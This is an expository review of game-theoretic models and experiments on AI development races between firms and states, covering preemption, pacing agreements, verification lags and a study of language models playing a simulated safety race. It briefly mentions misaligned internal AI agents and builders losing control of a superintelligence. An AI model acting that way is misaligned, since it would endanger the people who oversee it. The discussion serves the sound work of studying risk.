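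In Abraham and colleagues' model, each country chooses a normal or an accelerated pace, and exactly one of them will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most work. The winner gets A, the loser gets B, and both pay a cost c if either accelerates. Suppose A = 10, B = 4, and a country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a 25% chance of winning. Accelerating then raises a country's expected payoff by 1.5 before the cost. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if c is below 1.5 and a stag hunt if c is higher. At c = 12, even the winner of an accelerated race ends up with −2. A country that expects its rival to accelerate will still accelerate too, because keeping to the normal pace would halve its chance of winning and it would pay the full cost anyway. It will keep to the normal pace only if it thinks the chance that its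 rival will do the same is above 1.5 ÷ c, which is 75% at c = 2 and 12.5% at c = 12.

They also study a race that lasts many rounds, in which AGI might arrive in any round. Each country can then threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates even once. This threat can sustain restraint even where a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma, as long as AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and mutual caution is better for both countries in the meantime than mutual acceleration. The threat works only if each country can detect the other's acceleration.

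Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers the moment when a state has to deploy its AGI or let its rival deploy first. Suppose deployment is safe with 80% probability. Deploying subtracts 1 from a state's payoff, success adds a prize of 4, and ruin subtracts 20 from each state's payoff. The state that deploys expects 3.2 − 4 − 1, or −1.8. Its rival gets no prize but faces the same ruin, so it expects −4. Each state would therefore rather deploy than follow, even though it expects a loss. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this is true the "suicide region", and here it runs from 1.25 to 6.25. If ruin subtracts 40 instead, the upper limit rises to 11.25 and the lower limit stays the same. Making the disaster worse doesn't deter either state, because the expected loss from it is the same whether a state deploys or follows.

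This result assumes that if one state waits, the other will deploy. If the other would also wait, a state would compare −1.8 from deploying with 0 from waiting, and hold back. Tan accepts this distinction, saying that Abraham and colleagues model a choice made before the race, while he models one made once the rival is racing. The two models are therefore compatible, and both imply that the prospect of a large shared disaster can support a pause but can't end a race that each side expects to continue.

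Tan adds that a state may race because it thinks it is more careful than its rival. If it thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance, deploying first reduces its expected loss from ruin by 2. This exceeds the cost of deployment, so the state would deploy first even without a prize. If both states thought this of themselves, both would rush. Without such beliefs, guaranteeing the loser 44% of the prize in Tan's example would delay deployment until it was worthwhile for the two states together. A windfall clause is the same remedy and raises the same doubts about whether the winner would pay.

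Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, each spends a larger share on speed. Beyond a critical number, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has negative expected value. In a summary from UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had stayed in the market, so it may as well try to win. A rule that binds every firm would let them slow down without losing ground, which could explain why company leaders call for regulation while investing billions in development. If one firm can credibly commit to more safety, its competitors slow down too. When rival companies' leaders called for restraint in September 2026, Connor Martin wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are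 Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that competing incentives could still make a slowdown unlikely.

In an earlier model by one of the same economists, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), every competitor's system runs, so the least restrained one determines the risk. A competitor that is more careful than the rest gives up power without making anyone safer. All competitors therefore end up equally reckless, and how reckless they can be depends only on the one that values victory most. Reducing the others' enmity would make no difference. Two competitors are usually more dangerous than many in this model, because with more competitors a small increase in power is less likely to change who wins. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find the opposite, so the effect of adding competitors depends on how competitors gain an advantage.

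Polborn also finds that players can be extremely reckless even when victory matters little to them. If two players value winning at a tenth of the harm from a catastrophe (an e of about 0.09) and power only moderately affects who wins, they stop loosening restraints once 1% more power would reduce the chance of survival by about 0.02%. If the stronger player almost always wins, they might continue until the reduction is 2.4%, about a hundred times as much. Low enmity is therefore not enough to make a race safe when the stronger player almost always wins, as the 2013 model also implied for races with private information.

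### The case for racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, set out the argument for it as four claims: AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it could dominate everyone else, a country's security therefore depends on who builds it first, and other countries are racing or soon will be. They represent this view as a prisoner's dilemma in which a country's payoff is 4 if it races alone, 3 if nobody races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races.

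The LessWrong post quotes two writers who think a treaty couldn't solve the problem. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that governments that understood AI well enough to fear it would also see that being a few months behind could mean being behind forever. Each would then be tempted to break an agreement and would expect the others to do the same. Hunter Ash argues that nuclear deterrence is a poor precedent because a country can build nuclear weapons and hold them for retaliation without firing them, whereas he regards building a superintelligence and using it as the same act. He thinks a state that had paused would be unable to respond to a rival that built one in secret and kept control of it.

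This case for racing doesn't require anyone to think disaster unlikely. For example, a state might face a 20% chance of disaster and value losing at −9. If it is 70% sure that its rival will pause, it expects −2.7 from pausing and −2.2 from building, so it builds, although it would much prefer a mutual pause. The post is right that Ash's fear of losing can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, but that fear can make the trust needed for a pause very hard to achieve.

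Pausing also has drawbacks that the example leaves out. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention that safe AGI could cure diseases and speed up economic growth, and that a pause would delay these benefits. One reader of the post pointed out that the survival of the leaders making the decision might depend on how soon AI defeats ageing. If such benefits raised the value of winning from 1 to 3, a mutual pause would be stable only if the chance of disaster were above 25%, instead of 10%. Advocates of racing also say that alignment researchers need powerful systems to study and to help with their work, so a pause might slow safety research too.

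A pause at a high level of capability would answer part of this last argument. *Agreements Have a Clock* examines a plan in which researchers would spend the pause working with AI at the level of top human experts. But they would not have the more powerful systems that come later, and methods that control one generation might fail on the next.

Katzke and Futerman answer the argument about domination from its own premises. An AI that could overpower any army would be just as dangerous to its builders if they lost control of it. A rival that expected such an AI might also attack to prevent its completion, and even if the builders kept control, the AI could give a few people enough power to end democracy at home. Advocates who assume that victory would be decisive must therefore also assume a worse disaster, and both assumptions affect e. This weakens the case for racing against a rival that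 would pause. It weakens the case much less when the rival is certain to build, because the danger of losing control then already exists.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified if a rival is sure to race. They deny that the rival is sure to do so, and add that racing makes it more likely to race too. In a stag hunt, a state that races because it wrongly doubts that its rival will pause can therefore lead the rival to race.

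The remaining disagreement is about how much each side could know. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence projects would be hard to hide, because they need enormous data centres that other countries can observe. They expect a treaty on such projects to be easier to check than one on AI in general, which has too many civilian uses. They concede that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to build superintelligence with much less computing power. Verification would then be harder even if each side still preferred a mutual pause.

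## The Fudenberg and Koh models: seeing whether a rival has stopped

Teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level once, so they never see a rival slow down. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (July 2026) describes a race over time in which each firm decides only when to stop. Their second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), lets firms slow down and speed up again. Both papers are about firms, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

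### Where two firms stop

In the first model, two firms start with equal technology. Each advances its technology at the same constant speed until it stops, and it can't start again. Each firm earns profits throughout, and these rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The model has no finishing line or single winner.

While either firm is still advancing, both risk a disaster that would end all profits for good. The hazard, λ, is the rate at which disaster strikes. It depends on the frontier, meaning the technology of the more advanced firm, and never falls as the frontier advances. The danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so it ends when both firms have stopped.

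A firm deciding whether to go on a little longer weighs the percentage by which this would raise all its future profits against the hazard, the rate at which it risks losing them all. Once its rival has stopped, the firm will stop too as soon as the hazard exceeds the percentage gain.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm sees at once when the other stops, the frontier never passes the point where the two rates are equal for firms that are level. Suppose both firms have reached that point. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and have no reason to go on alone, so stopping brings it a safe future with the two firms level. If it went on instead, the best it could hope for is that its rival stood still. Even then the extra profit wouldn't be worth the risk, so both firms stop.

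Past this limit, a firm wants to stop if its rival stops too, as in a stag hunt. If each firm can instantly see whether the other has stopped, both stop, because the first to stop knows the other will follow.

### How rivalry moves the limit

One of the paper's examples is a "score contest", in which each firm earns a share of a prize. The prize grows at the rate β with the firm's own technology. The parameter γ sets how much the share depends on the firms' relative position. At γ = 0 each firm gets half whichever is ahead, and at γ = 1 a firm one unit ahead gets 73%.

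When the firms are level, a small advance raises a firm's profit at the rate β + γ/2. If the hazard starts at λ0 and grows at the rate κ, the upper limit on the frontier is

(1/κ) × log((β + γ/2)/λ0),

or zero if the hazard is already too high at the start. The table uses the paper's values of β = 0.3, κ = 0.4 and λ0 = 0.2. The last column follows from adding up the hazard along the way.

| Weight on relative position γ | Upper limit | Risk of disaster before the limit |
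|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 58% |
| 1 | 3.5 | 78% |
| 2 | 4.7 | 94% |

The firms don't always go as far as the limit. At γ = 1, the frontier can end anywhere from 1.9 to 3.5. A firm would stop at 1.9 if its rival had never left the starting point. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh calculate, the firms stop together at the limit until γ reaches about 1.8. When γ is higher, one firm stops early, and its rival is then so far ahead that it has less to gain from continuing.

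Both firms would be best off stopping together at 1.0, whatever the value of γ. Firms that stay level split the prize equally, so neither gains from the race for position. But if one firm stopped at 1.0 when γ is 1, the other would go on alone to about 2.3. Instant observation therefore prevents an endless race but still allows one much longer than either firm would like.

#### Why γ is not enmity

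Enmity (e) and γ both make the race more dangerous, but e measures how much a competitor minds a rival's victory, while γ affects how much a firm gains by getting slightly ahead. In the 2013 model these are almost the same thing, because a team that wins also prevents its rival from winning. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that advances does not hinder its rival.

Another of their examples separates the two by letting a firm's profit rise at the rate α with its own technology and fall at the rate b with its rival's. The upper limit is then log(α/λ0)/κ, which doesn't depend on b. With the same hazard as before, the limit is 2.3 if α is 0.5 and b is 0.25. Swapping the two values lowers the limit to 0.6.

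These two races have the same enmity if ending one unit ahead counts as winning and one unit behind as losing, which is a reasonable translation. A disaster leaves a firm with nothing, so e is 1 − exp(−(α + b)), or about 0.53 in both. The safety of this kind of race therefore depends on why a competitor minds losing. It has a reason to race longer if it would miss the profits from its own progress, but not if it minds only because its rival's progress hurts it.

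Enmity also rises with the size of the lead. It is zero when the firms are level and approaches 1 when one is far ahead. It never exceeds 1, because even a firm far behind earns some profit.

### When news of a stop arrives late

Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that when a firm stops, its rival finds out only after a random delay. The average delay is 1/ω, where ω is the transparency of the race. A firm that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has already stopped. A firm that has stopped falls further behind, and the danger continues until its rival hears and stops too.

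Below a certain level of transparency, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium. The threshold is simple in the example with α and b if the hazard is constant and greater than α, so that firms with instant observation would stop immediately. It is

rα ÷ (λ − α + b),

where r is the rate at which firms discount future profits.

The paper sets r = 0.1, α = 0.5, b = 0.25 and λ = 1, which gives a threshold of 1/15. Racing until disaster is then an equilibrium only if news takes at least 15 units of time to arrive on average, although disaster ends a race after one unit on average. At the threshold, a firm that stops has about a 6% chance that its rival will hear in time. Even that chance can justify stopping, because a safe future is worth 10 units of current profit and an endless race is worth 1.2.

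A delay in learning that a rival has stopped does more harm when firms are impatient and the race is only a little too dangerous. If r is 0.5 and λ is 0.6, a safe future is worth 2 units of current profit, and racing until disaster is an equilibrium whenever the average delay is 1.4 or more. With an average delay of 1.4, if one firm stops first, there is a 54% chance that its rival will find out before disaster.

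A larger b lowers the threshold, so firms that suffer more from each other's progress find it easier to stop. This is because racing forever would expose them to that harm for as long as they survive.

Both firms stopping immediately is an equilibrium even below the threshold. Above the threshold in this example, the firms always stop eventually, but each would prefer the other to stop first. With the paper's values and an average delay of 0.1, stopping second is worth 9.5 and stopping first 8.9. But while both hold out for this advantage, payoffs fall by about 7.5 per unit of time. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when news is fast enough, the firms' expected overshoot of the limit is at most roughly proportional to the delay.

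### Doubting that the rival will ever stop

So far, each firm has been sure that its rival is rational. The paper then adds a chance that the rival is a "crazy" type that never stops. A firm convinced that disaster was impossible would behave the same way. In this model, trust is the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational.

Rational firms can stop in two ways. Both can stop at a time they both expect, without waiting for news of each other. Or one can stop first, and the other can follow when it learns of this. The second way is more demanding for the firm that stops first, because it has to accept falling behind until its rival finds out.

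Fudenberg and Koh find three zones of trust. When trust is low, no firm stops in any equilibrium, and disaster is certain. When trust is intermediate, rational firms may either stop together immediately or race until disaster. When trust is high, stopping first becomes worthwhile if the rival would otherwise keep racing. The upper bound on the chance that two rational firms race forever then falls with the square of the odds that a rival is rational.

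Faster news about whether a rival has stopped makes stopping first more attractive, because the rival follows sooner. But it also gives a firm more reason to break a plan to stop together, since the firm can race a little longer and stop only after it has proof that its rival stopped.

The table shows the value of each choice in units of current profit, calculated from the paper's formulas with r = 0.5, α = 0.5, b = 0.25 and λ = 0.6. The calculation assumes that each firm believes there is a 75% chance that its rival is rational.

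| Average delay | Stop together | Wait for proof of the rival's stop | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.69 | 1.66 | 1.00 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1.69 | 1.70 | 1.14 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.69 | 1.74 | 1.30 | 1.18 |

With an average delay of 2, a firm that expects a rational rival to stop immediately does best to stop as well. At a delay of 1, it does slightly better to wait for proof that the rival has stopped. The rival has the same incentive to wait, so a plan to stop together fails. Stopping first is still worse than racing, so both firms race until disaster. At a delay of 0.5, stopping first is better than racing, and one firm can stop while the other waits to learn of this and then stops too.

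In this example, delays between about 0.9 and 1.3 are the worst. A government that cut the average delay from 2 to 1 could turn a race that rational firms might have ended into one that always ends in disaster. Cutting it to 0.5 would make a stop possible again but wouldn't undo all the harm. If both firms stop together at a delay of 2, disaster happens only when at least one of them is the type that never stops, which is 44% of the time. If one firm stops first at a delay of 0.5, the total risk is about 57%, because disaster may happen before the other firm learns of the stop.

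The same reversal occurs only at very low trust with the values in the paper's illustration. Fudenberg and Koh show it for firms that each give the other about an 8% chance of being rational. The chance that both are rational is then less than 1%, so disaster is almost certain whatever a rational firm does. The reversal matters much more when a safe future is worth only a little more than the race, as in the table.

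With the values in the table, firms race until disaster in every equilibrium if each gives the other less than about a 35% chance of being rational, even if each would learn instantly that the other had stopped. With the paper's values, the threshold is about 5%.

### Slowing down without stopping

In September 2026, Amodei argued for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* studies when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them.

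Each firm can choose any speed between 0 and 1 and change it at any time. A safety threshold rises at a constant speed g, which is below full speed. The firms face no risk while the frontier is at or below the threshold, and pacing means moving along the threshold at speed g. Above the threshold, the hazard depends on how far ahead the frontier is, and it continues during a pause until the threshold catches up. In the first model, the hazard ends as soon as both firms stop.

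The results are easiest to see when the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ. Profits depend on α and b as before. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − b). If one firm races while its rival paces, its profits grow faster by a larger amount, (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress doesn't offset its own. These two numbers divide the possible races into three regions.

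| Hazard λ | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − b) | Racing only |
| Between the two | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

In the lowest region, racing together is worth more than pacing together, and a firm can secure at least the value of racing whatever its rival does. In the highest region, the danger is so great that a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

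In the middle region, both firms prefer pacing together to racing together, but neither can bring it about alone, because a firm that slows down while its rival races only falls behind. In one of the paper's examples, α = 2, b = 1, g = 0.5 and r = 3, so the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, pacing together is worth 0.40 and racing together is worth 0.34.

The width of the middle region is (1 − g)b. If firms suffer more from each other's progress, each gains more when the other slows down, so pacing becomes an equilibrium at lower hazards, but it doesn't become any easier for a firm to slow down alone.

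Faster safety research favours pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75 in the example, the boundaries fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and a hazard of 0.9 is high enough to rule out racing. This effect is limited when the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, because fast safety progress then also keeps racing firms close to the threshold, where racing is less dangerous. Racing can therefore remain an equilibrium even if safety advances at almost full speed.

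These regions assume that firms respond only to their current positions. Firms that remember how they got there can also threaten to race forever if either departs from the agreed pace. For hazards up to (1 − g)α, this threat is credible and sustains pacing whenever both firms prefer pacing to racing. But cooperation between firms isn't always safe. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* shows that they can sometimes earn more by taking turns to make risky advances than by pacing.

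### Models that rivals can't see

AI companies have models that they haven't released. In an extension of the second paper, a developer deploys a model only after a fixed lag. Until then, the rival can't see the model, and the model earns nothing and creates no risk.

A firm that breaks an agreement to pace can therefore race unseen for the whole lag. By the time its rival notices and starts to race, the cheat has a lead of (1 − g) times the lag, which the rival can't close because neither firm can exceed full speed. In the example with α = 2, b = 1, g = 0.5 and r = 3, the paper's formula gives the following limits.

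| Hazard λ | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or below | pacing fails at any lag |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or above | no limit |

Hidden models therefore matter most in the middle region, where firms need each other's restraint. A short lag makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it, since racing together is an equilibrium at every lag in this version.

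*Cooperating against Catastrophe* concludes that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. It suggests using evaluators who work inside a company, such as METR, which assesses the risks of advanced AI. Such an evaluator would shorten the lag between an advance and its discovery without requiring the company to release the model.

The lag that an agreement can tolerate may also shrink over time. In the pause that *Agreements Have a Clock* examines, a laggard that starts six months behind would at first need 12 months to catch up with a leader that stood still. After two years of growth in computing power, it would need only 5.7 months, so the leader would have less time to respond to cheating.

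In the paper's example, the agreement needs a response time of at least about 6.9 months, because with less time the monitoring would cost more than the countries gain from the pause. It therefore lasts until about month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to about month 32, and doubling the cost prevents it from starting. For the agreement to last the planned five years, monitoring that was good enough when the countries signed would have to become cheaper or faster, or the countries would need to strengthen the agreement in other ways, such as joint commitments to safety research.

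### Why this doesn't contradict the 2013 result

In the 2013 model, disaster is least likely when nobody knows anyone's capability, but in the Fudenberg and Koh models better information often helps, mainly because firms can respond to what they see. A team in the 2013 model can use information about its rival only to judge whether it would gain by cutting its own safety. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can expect its rival to stop in return, but only if the rival finds out.

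The information is also about a rival's conduct rather than its capability. Both firms in *Racing to Ruin* advance at the same speed, so each knows exactly how capable the other is while both race. A firm can be unsure only about whether its rival has stopped.

The two kinds of information are harder to separate in practice. In the version with hidden models, a firm detects cheating by observing its rival's capability. Keeping capabilities secret, which is sometimes better in the 2013 model, would therefore also hide violations of an agreement. An inspector who reported only whether each firm had kept to the agreed pace would reveal less, but two firms that started level and kept to the same pace would still know they were level. If the agreement then collapsed into a race like the one in the 2013 model, with no luck, that knowledge would lead both to take no precautions.

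Laboratories can go further than revealing their capability or conduct by publishing the research itself. Bostrom worried that this would bring rivals closer together and make the end of a race more dangerous. Gan finds the opposite in a model of three laboratories that immediately publish every advance in capability. No laboratory can get ahead, so none gains a larger share of the prize by hurrying. Each laboratory's research also advances the whole industry, so each takes account of all the danger it adds. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 6%, the same as under a common limit on research.

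That result depends on laboratories publishing everything immediately. If they publish late or keep some work private, they can get ahead again and part of the race returns. Findings would also reach foreign rivals, which Gan's model leaves out. Bostrom's concern applies to a leader that gives up an advantage while others keep racing, so Gan and Bostrom could both be right about different kinds of publication.

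### Limits of the two models

The upper limit in *Racing to Ruin* depends heavily on the danger ending when development stops. If a finished AI remains dangerous, firms bear that risk whether they stop or not, and only its growth gives them a reason to stop. Fudenberg and Koh show that the hazard λ in the stopping rule is then replaced by its rate of increase divided by r + λ. In the score contest with r = 0.1, the limit stays at 1.0 when γ is 0 but disappears when γ is 0.2 or more. A constant hazard can't stop the race, however severe it is. Adding the same amount to a rising hazard at every stage prolongs the race, because firms that already face a high risk have less to lose.

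The assumption that stopping is irreversible also matters. If firms could start again, the threat to resume could support an earlier stop, but the proof of the upper limit would no longer hold, and races could go past that limit. The second model allows firms to resume, but it assumes that safety progress has a fixed speed, which a real pause could raise or lower.

Firms in both models know the hazard and agree about it, but real laboratories and governments disagree widely about the danger. The crazy type represents only the extreme case, a competitor that nothing will stop. The models also assume that news of a stop is always true. If a firm could fake a stop, or an inspector sometimes reported one by mistake, rivals would have less reason to stop too.

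The assumption that undeployed models create no risk is especially doubtful. METR's report of May 2026, which *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites, assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents that companies use internally. If internal models can cause a disaster, a firm that raced in secret would endanger both firms before its rival could see anything. A firm that understood this risk would have less reason to race in secret, but doing so would be more dangerous.

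Both models also have only two firms. The proof of the upper limit extends to more firms, since each remaining firm has a reason to stop once the others have, but it applies only when the race is dangerous enough that a single remaining firm would stop. In Gan's model, where three laboratories each choose a constant pace, restraint by one has a weaker effect. If one cuts its research to the level that would be best for all three, the other two reduce the share of computing power they devote to research only from 50% to 35%, because they still compete with each other. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that a rule binding all three would achieve.

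## Experiments with people and language models

The models described so far predict what competitors would do if they calculated well. Two studies published in the summer of 2026 recorded what people and language models did in a simulated race. Both used a game derived from a 2019 game in which a reckless player endangers only itself, so their results are only indirect evidence about the 2013 model.

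### The Han race game

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) model a race that takes a fixed number of steps. Each round, a player develops its AI safely or unsafely. Safe development has a small cost and moves the player forward one step. Unsafe development is free and moves the player forward v steps, where v is more than 1. Players divide each round's income in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins a large prize.

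Unsafe players may suffer a setback that wipes out everything they have earned. The chance of a setback is p for a player that is always unsafe and half of p for one that is unsafe half the time. A safe rival loses nothing when this happens.

Han and colleagues simulate a population in which players tend to copy whoever earns more, rather than assuming that players calculate an equilibrium. Some players are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start safely and then copy their rival's last move.

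When the prize is near and much larger than the income from each round, two thresholds describe the results. If all players are unsafe, they reach the prize v times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − p. Players therefore earn more by all being safe if p is above 1 − 1/v, which is 33% when v is 1.5.

Unsafe play can spread well beyond that point. Players who make the same choice share the prize, but an unsafe player takes all of it from a safe rival. If both kinds of rival are equally common, the unsafe player collects three times as much of the prize, and v times as fast. Safe play spreads only if p is above 1 − 1/(3v), or 78% when v is 1.5. When p is between 33% and 78%, players drift into unsafe development although all would earn more by being safe. With five competitors, the upper threshold rises to 94%, because a larger group is more likely to contain an unsafe player who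 takes the prize.

Below 33%, Han and colleagues consider unsafe development better for everyone. When the prize is remote, they also find cases where players are too careful and regulators should encourage risk. In both conclusions, they count only the players' own earnings. In the 2013 model, by contrast, a disaster hits every team, so the teams as a whole never benefit from the winner being less safe at any enmity (e) up to 1.

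Han and colleagues also try a version in which a setback hurts the safe rival too. When the prize is near, both thresholds stay the same. A safe player racing an unsafe one would lose the prize anyway, so the setback takes almost nothing more from it. In the 2013 model's terms, e is close to 1 here, because a rival's victory leaves the loser about as badly off as a disaster. This version therefore can't show what happens when losing is less bad.

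A follow-up, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, drops the assumption that every player is equally likely to meet every other. Unsafe play becomes much rarer when a few players compete with many others and most compete with only a few. Arranging the players on a regular grid makes hardly any difference.

### An experiment with pairs of people

Fernández Domingos and Han turned the game into an online experiment and reported it in July 2026. They recruited 471 people through the platform Prolific, and 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time. About 44% of the people in the main analysis were South African, and their average age was 28.

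Each participant played a company in a technology race against one other participant. A safe choice moved the company one step, and an unsafe choice moved it 1.5 steps. If both players chose safe, each earned 1 unit for the round, and if both chose unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6.

Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The average length was 9.6 rounds. Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split them. Only winners and tied players could suffer a setback, which made them lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, multiplied by the player's share of unsafe choices.

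The players chose at the same time and could see each other's previous move, earnings, accumulated risk and position. In the terms used for the other models, they had public information about position and learned about each other's conduct after every round.

The table shows how often people made the unsafe choice from the second round on. The other columns give a player's expected earnings, calculated with Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas, if both players always made the same choice.

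| Maximum setback risk | Unsafe choices | Earnings, both always safe | Earnings, both always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 56% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 56% | 59 | 7 |

Raising a winner's maximum risk of losing everything from 10% to 90% made constant unsafe play about a ninth as rewarding, but reduced unsafe choices by only 8 percentage points. In the 90% group, a winner who had made unsafe choices 56% of the time had an even chance of losing everything.

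Fernández Domingos and Han registered a prediction that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. They added the 10% group after seeing that people didn't behave as their original model predicted. The difference between that group and the other two is modest but statistically significant.

### Copying a rival and falling behind

Before the race, each participant chose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to a coin toss between 2 and 70. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered a prediction that attitudes to risk would influence how often people were unsafe in the race, but they found no significant link.

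The rival's last move was a much better predictor. According to the main analysis, a player with a 50% chance of being unsafe after a round in which both players were safe would have a 65% chance if the rival had been unsafe instead. For a player who has just been unsafe, the same change in the rival's move raises a 50% chance to 73%. People who were unsafe in the first round were also somewhat more likely to be unsafe later.

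The evidence on falling behind is weaker, although the paper's title emphasises it. If both players had just been safe, being one step further ahead lowered a 50% chance of an unsafe choice to about 43%. This result is only just statistically significant, and is not significant if the analysis leaves out players' first moves. Among players who had just been unsafe, the estimated chance of another unsafe choice was slightly higher for those further ahead. A simpler analysis, which fits a single effect of position for all players, also finds no sign that leaders were safer.

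The effect of leading is hard to measure partly because unsafe choices put a player ahead. Habitually unsafe players will often be in the lead, which can hide any tendency for players to choose more safely once they are ahead. The experiment didn't assign positions at random, so it can't separate the effect of leading from players' habits.

A trailing player also has a reason other than fear to be unsafe. Setbacks hit only players who win or tie, so a player with no hope of catching up earns 1.4 more units per round by being unsafe, without any risk. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model, by contrast, a trailing player that takes risks might cause a disaster that hurts it too.

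Even the size of the effect of the rival's move is uncertain. Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered analysis allows for some pairs being less safe overall than others. Suppose a player has a 50% chance of playing unsafe after a round in which both players were safe. In this analysis, changing the rival's move in that round to unsafe would raise the chance only to 57%, and the effect narrowly misses significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect pairs in which both players were inclined to be unsafe from the start. The researchers found the patterns of copying and position by exploring the data, and they warn against treating them as proof of cause.

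#### A model with four strategies

To explain the results, Fernández Domingos and Han add a fourth strategy to the three in the 2019 game. A player using it starts with an unsafe move and then copies the rival. Like the original conditional strategy, it is a form of "tit for tat", which people often use in repeated prisoner's dilemmas.

In this model, always being safe is never an equilibrium. An opponent who makes one unsafe move and then copies the other player's safe moves finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize at little risk. When the maximum risk is 10% or 60%, both players are unsafe throughout in every equilibrium. When it is 90%, the only equilibrium is for both players to start safely and then copy each other.

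The switch happens because losing becomes better than tying. If both players are always unsafe, they tie, and each expects 27 units at a maximum of 60% but only 7 at 90%. A player who starts safely against an always-unsafe rival and then copies the rival's moves stays half a step behind, loses the prize, and keeps about 17 units from the rounds. At 90%, a player therefore does better by letting the rival win and take the risk. This wouldn't be true if the disaster were shared, because the loser would suffer too.

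If players reliably copied whoever earned more, the model would predict almost entirely unsafe play at 10% and 60% risk and almost none at 90%. People's actual play was much less extreme. Fernández Domingos and Han get a much better fit by making imitation unreliable, so that a player copies someone who earns 50 units more only about 62% of the time, and by letting players switch strategy at random 5% of the time. The model then matches the small difference between the 60% and 90% groups and the larger difference between those two and the 10% group. But none of its strategies depends on a player's position in the race, so it explains how unsafe moves can spread by copying but not the effect of falling behind.

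### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) compared these people with seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Five of the seven were small, fast versions of their makers' models. Each model raced against a copy of itself 30 times, ten at each maximum risk. Before every choice, the prompt gave the round, the maximum risk, the visible state of the race and the previous moves. A separate program calculated the results.

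Over the first five rounds, people were unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22%, Claude Opus 5 at 33% and GPT-5.4-nano at 54%. The table shows how five of the models responded to the maximum risk over whole races.

| Player | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (from round 2) | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
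| Gemini-3-Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The Gemini models responded to risk more than people did, and the two OpenAI models hardly responded at all. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. It therefore followed whichever of the two uniform policies in the earnings table earned a pair more at each of those risk levels.

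GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human one, but the models' races were generally much more alike than people's. When Pham and colleagues sorted the opening five rounds into eleven common patterns, people produced all eleven, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into two. Some of this difference arises because the human sample contains hundreds of individuals, while each model is more like one individual playing repeatedly, so a mixed group of models would look more varied.

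Pham and colleagues also measured which facts about the race best predicted a player's next choice. For people, the best predictor was the rival's last move, although even all the facts together predicted their choices little better than chance. For GPT-5-nano it was the distance between the players, and for two of the Gemini models it was the maximum risk. Claude Sonnet 5 was the most like people, with the rival's last move again the best predictor.

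#### Prompts and comprehension

In other races, the prompt described the company's executive as having one of six attitudes to risk. The boldest description produced 50 to 98 percentage points more unsafe play than the most cautious one, depending on the model. This is consistent with the human result, because a person's choice of gamble reveals an existing attitude, while a description in the prompt works more like an instruction.

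The models' choices may also depend on misunderstandings. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model that isn't one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected earnings correctly 17% of the time. Its choices sometimes changed when the researchers told a different story about the same game. Stronger models such as Claude Opus 5 may not fail in these ways, but the study doesn't show that they understood the race.

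#### Three to five players

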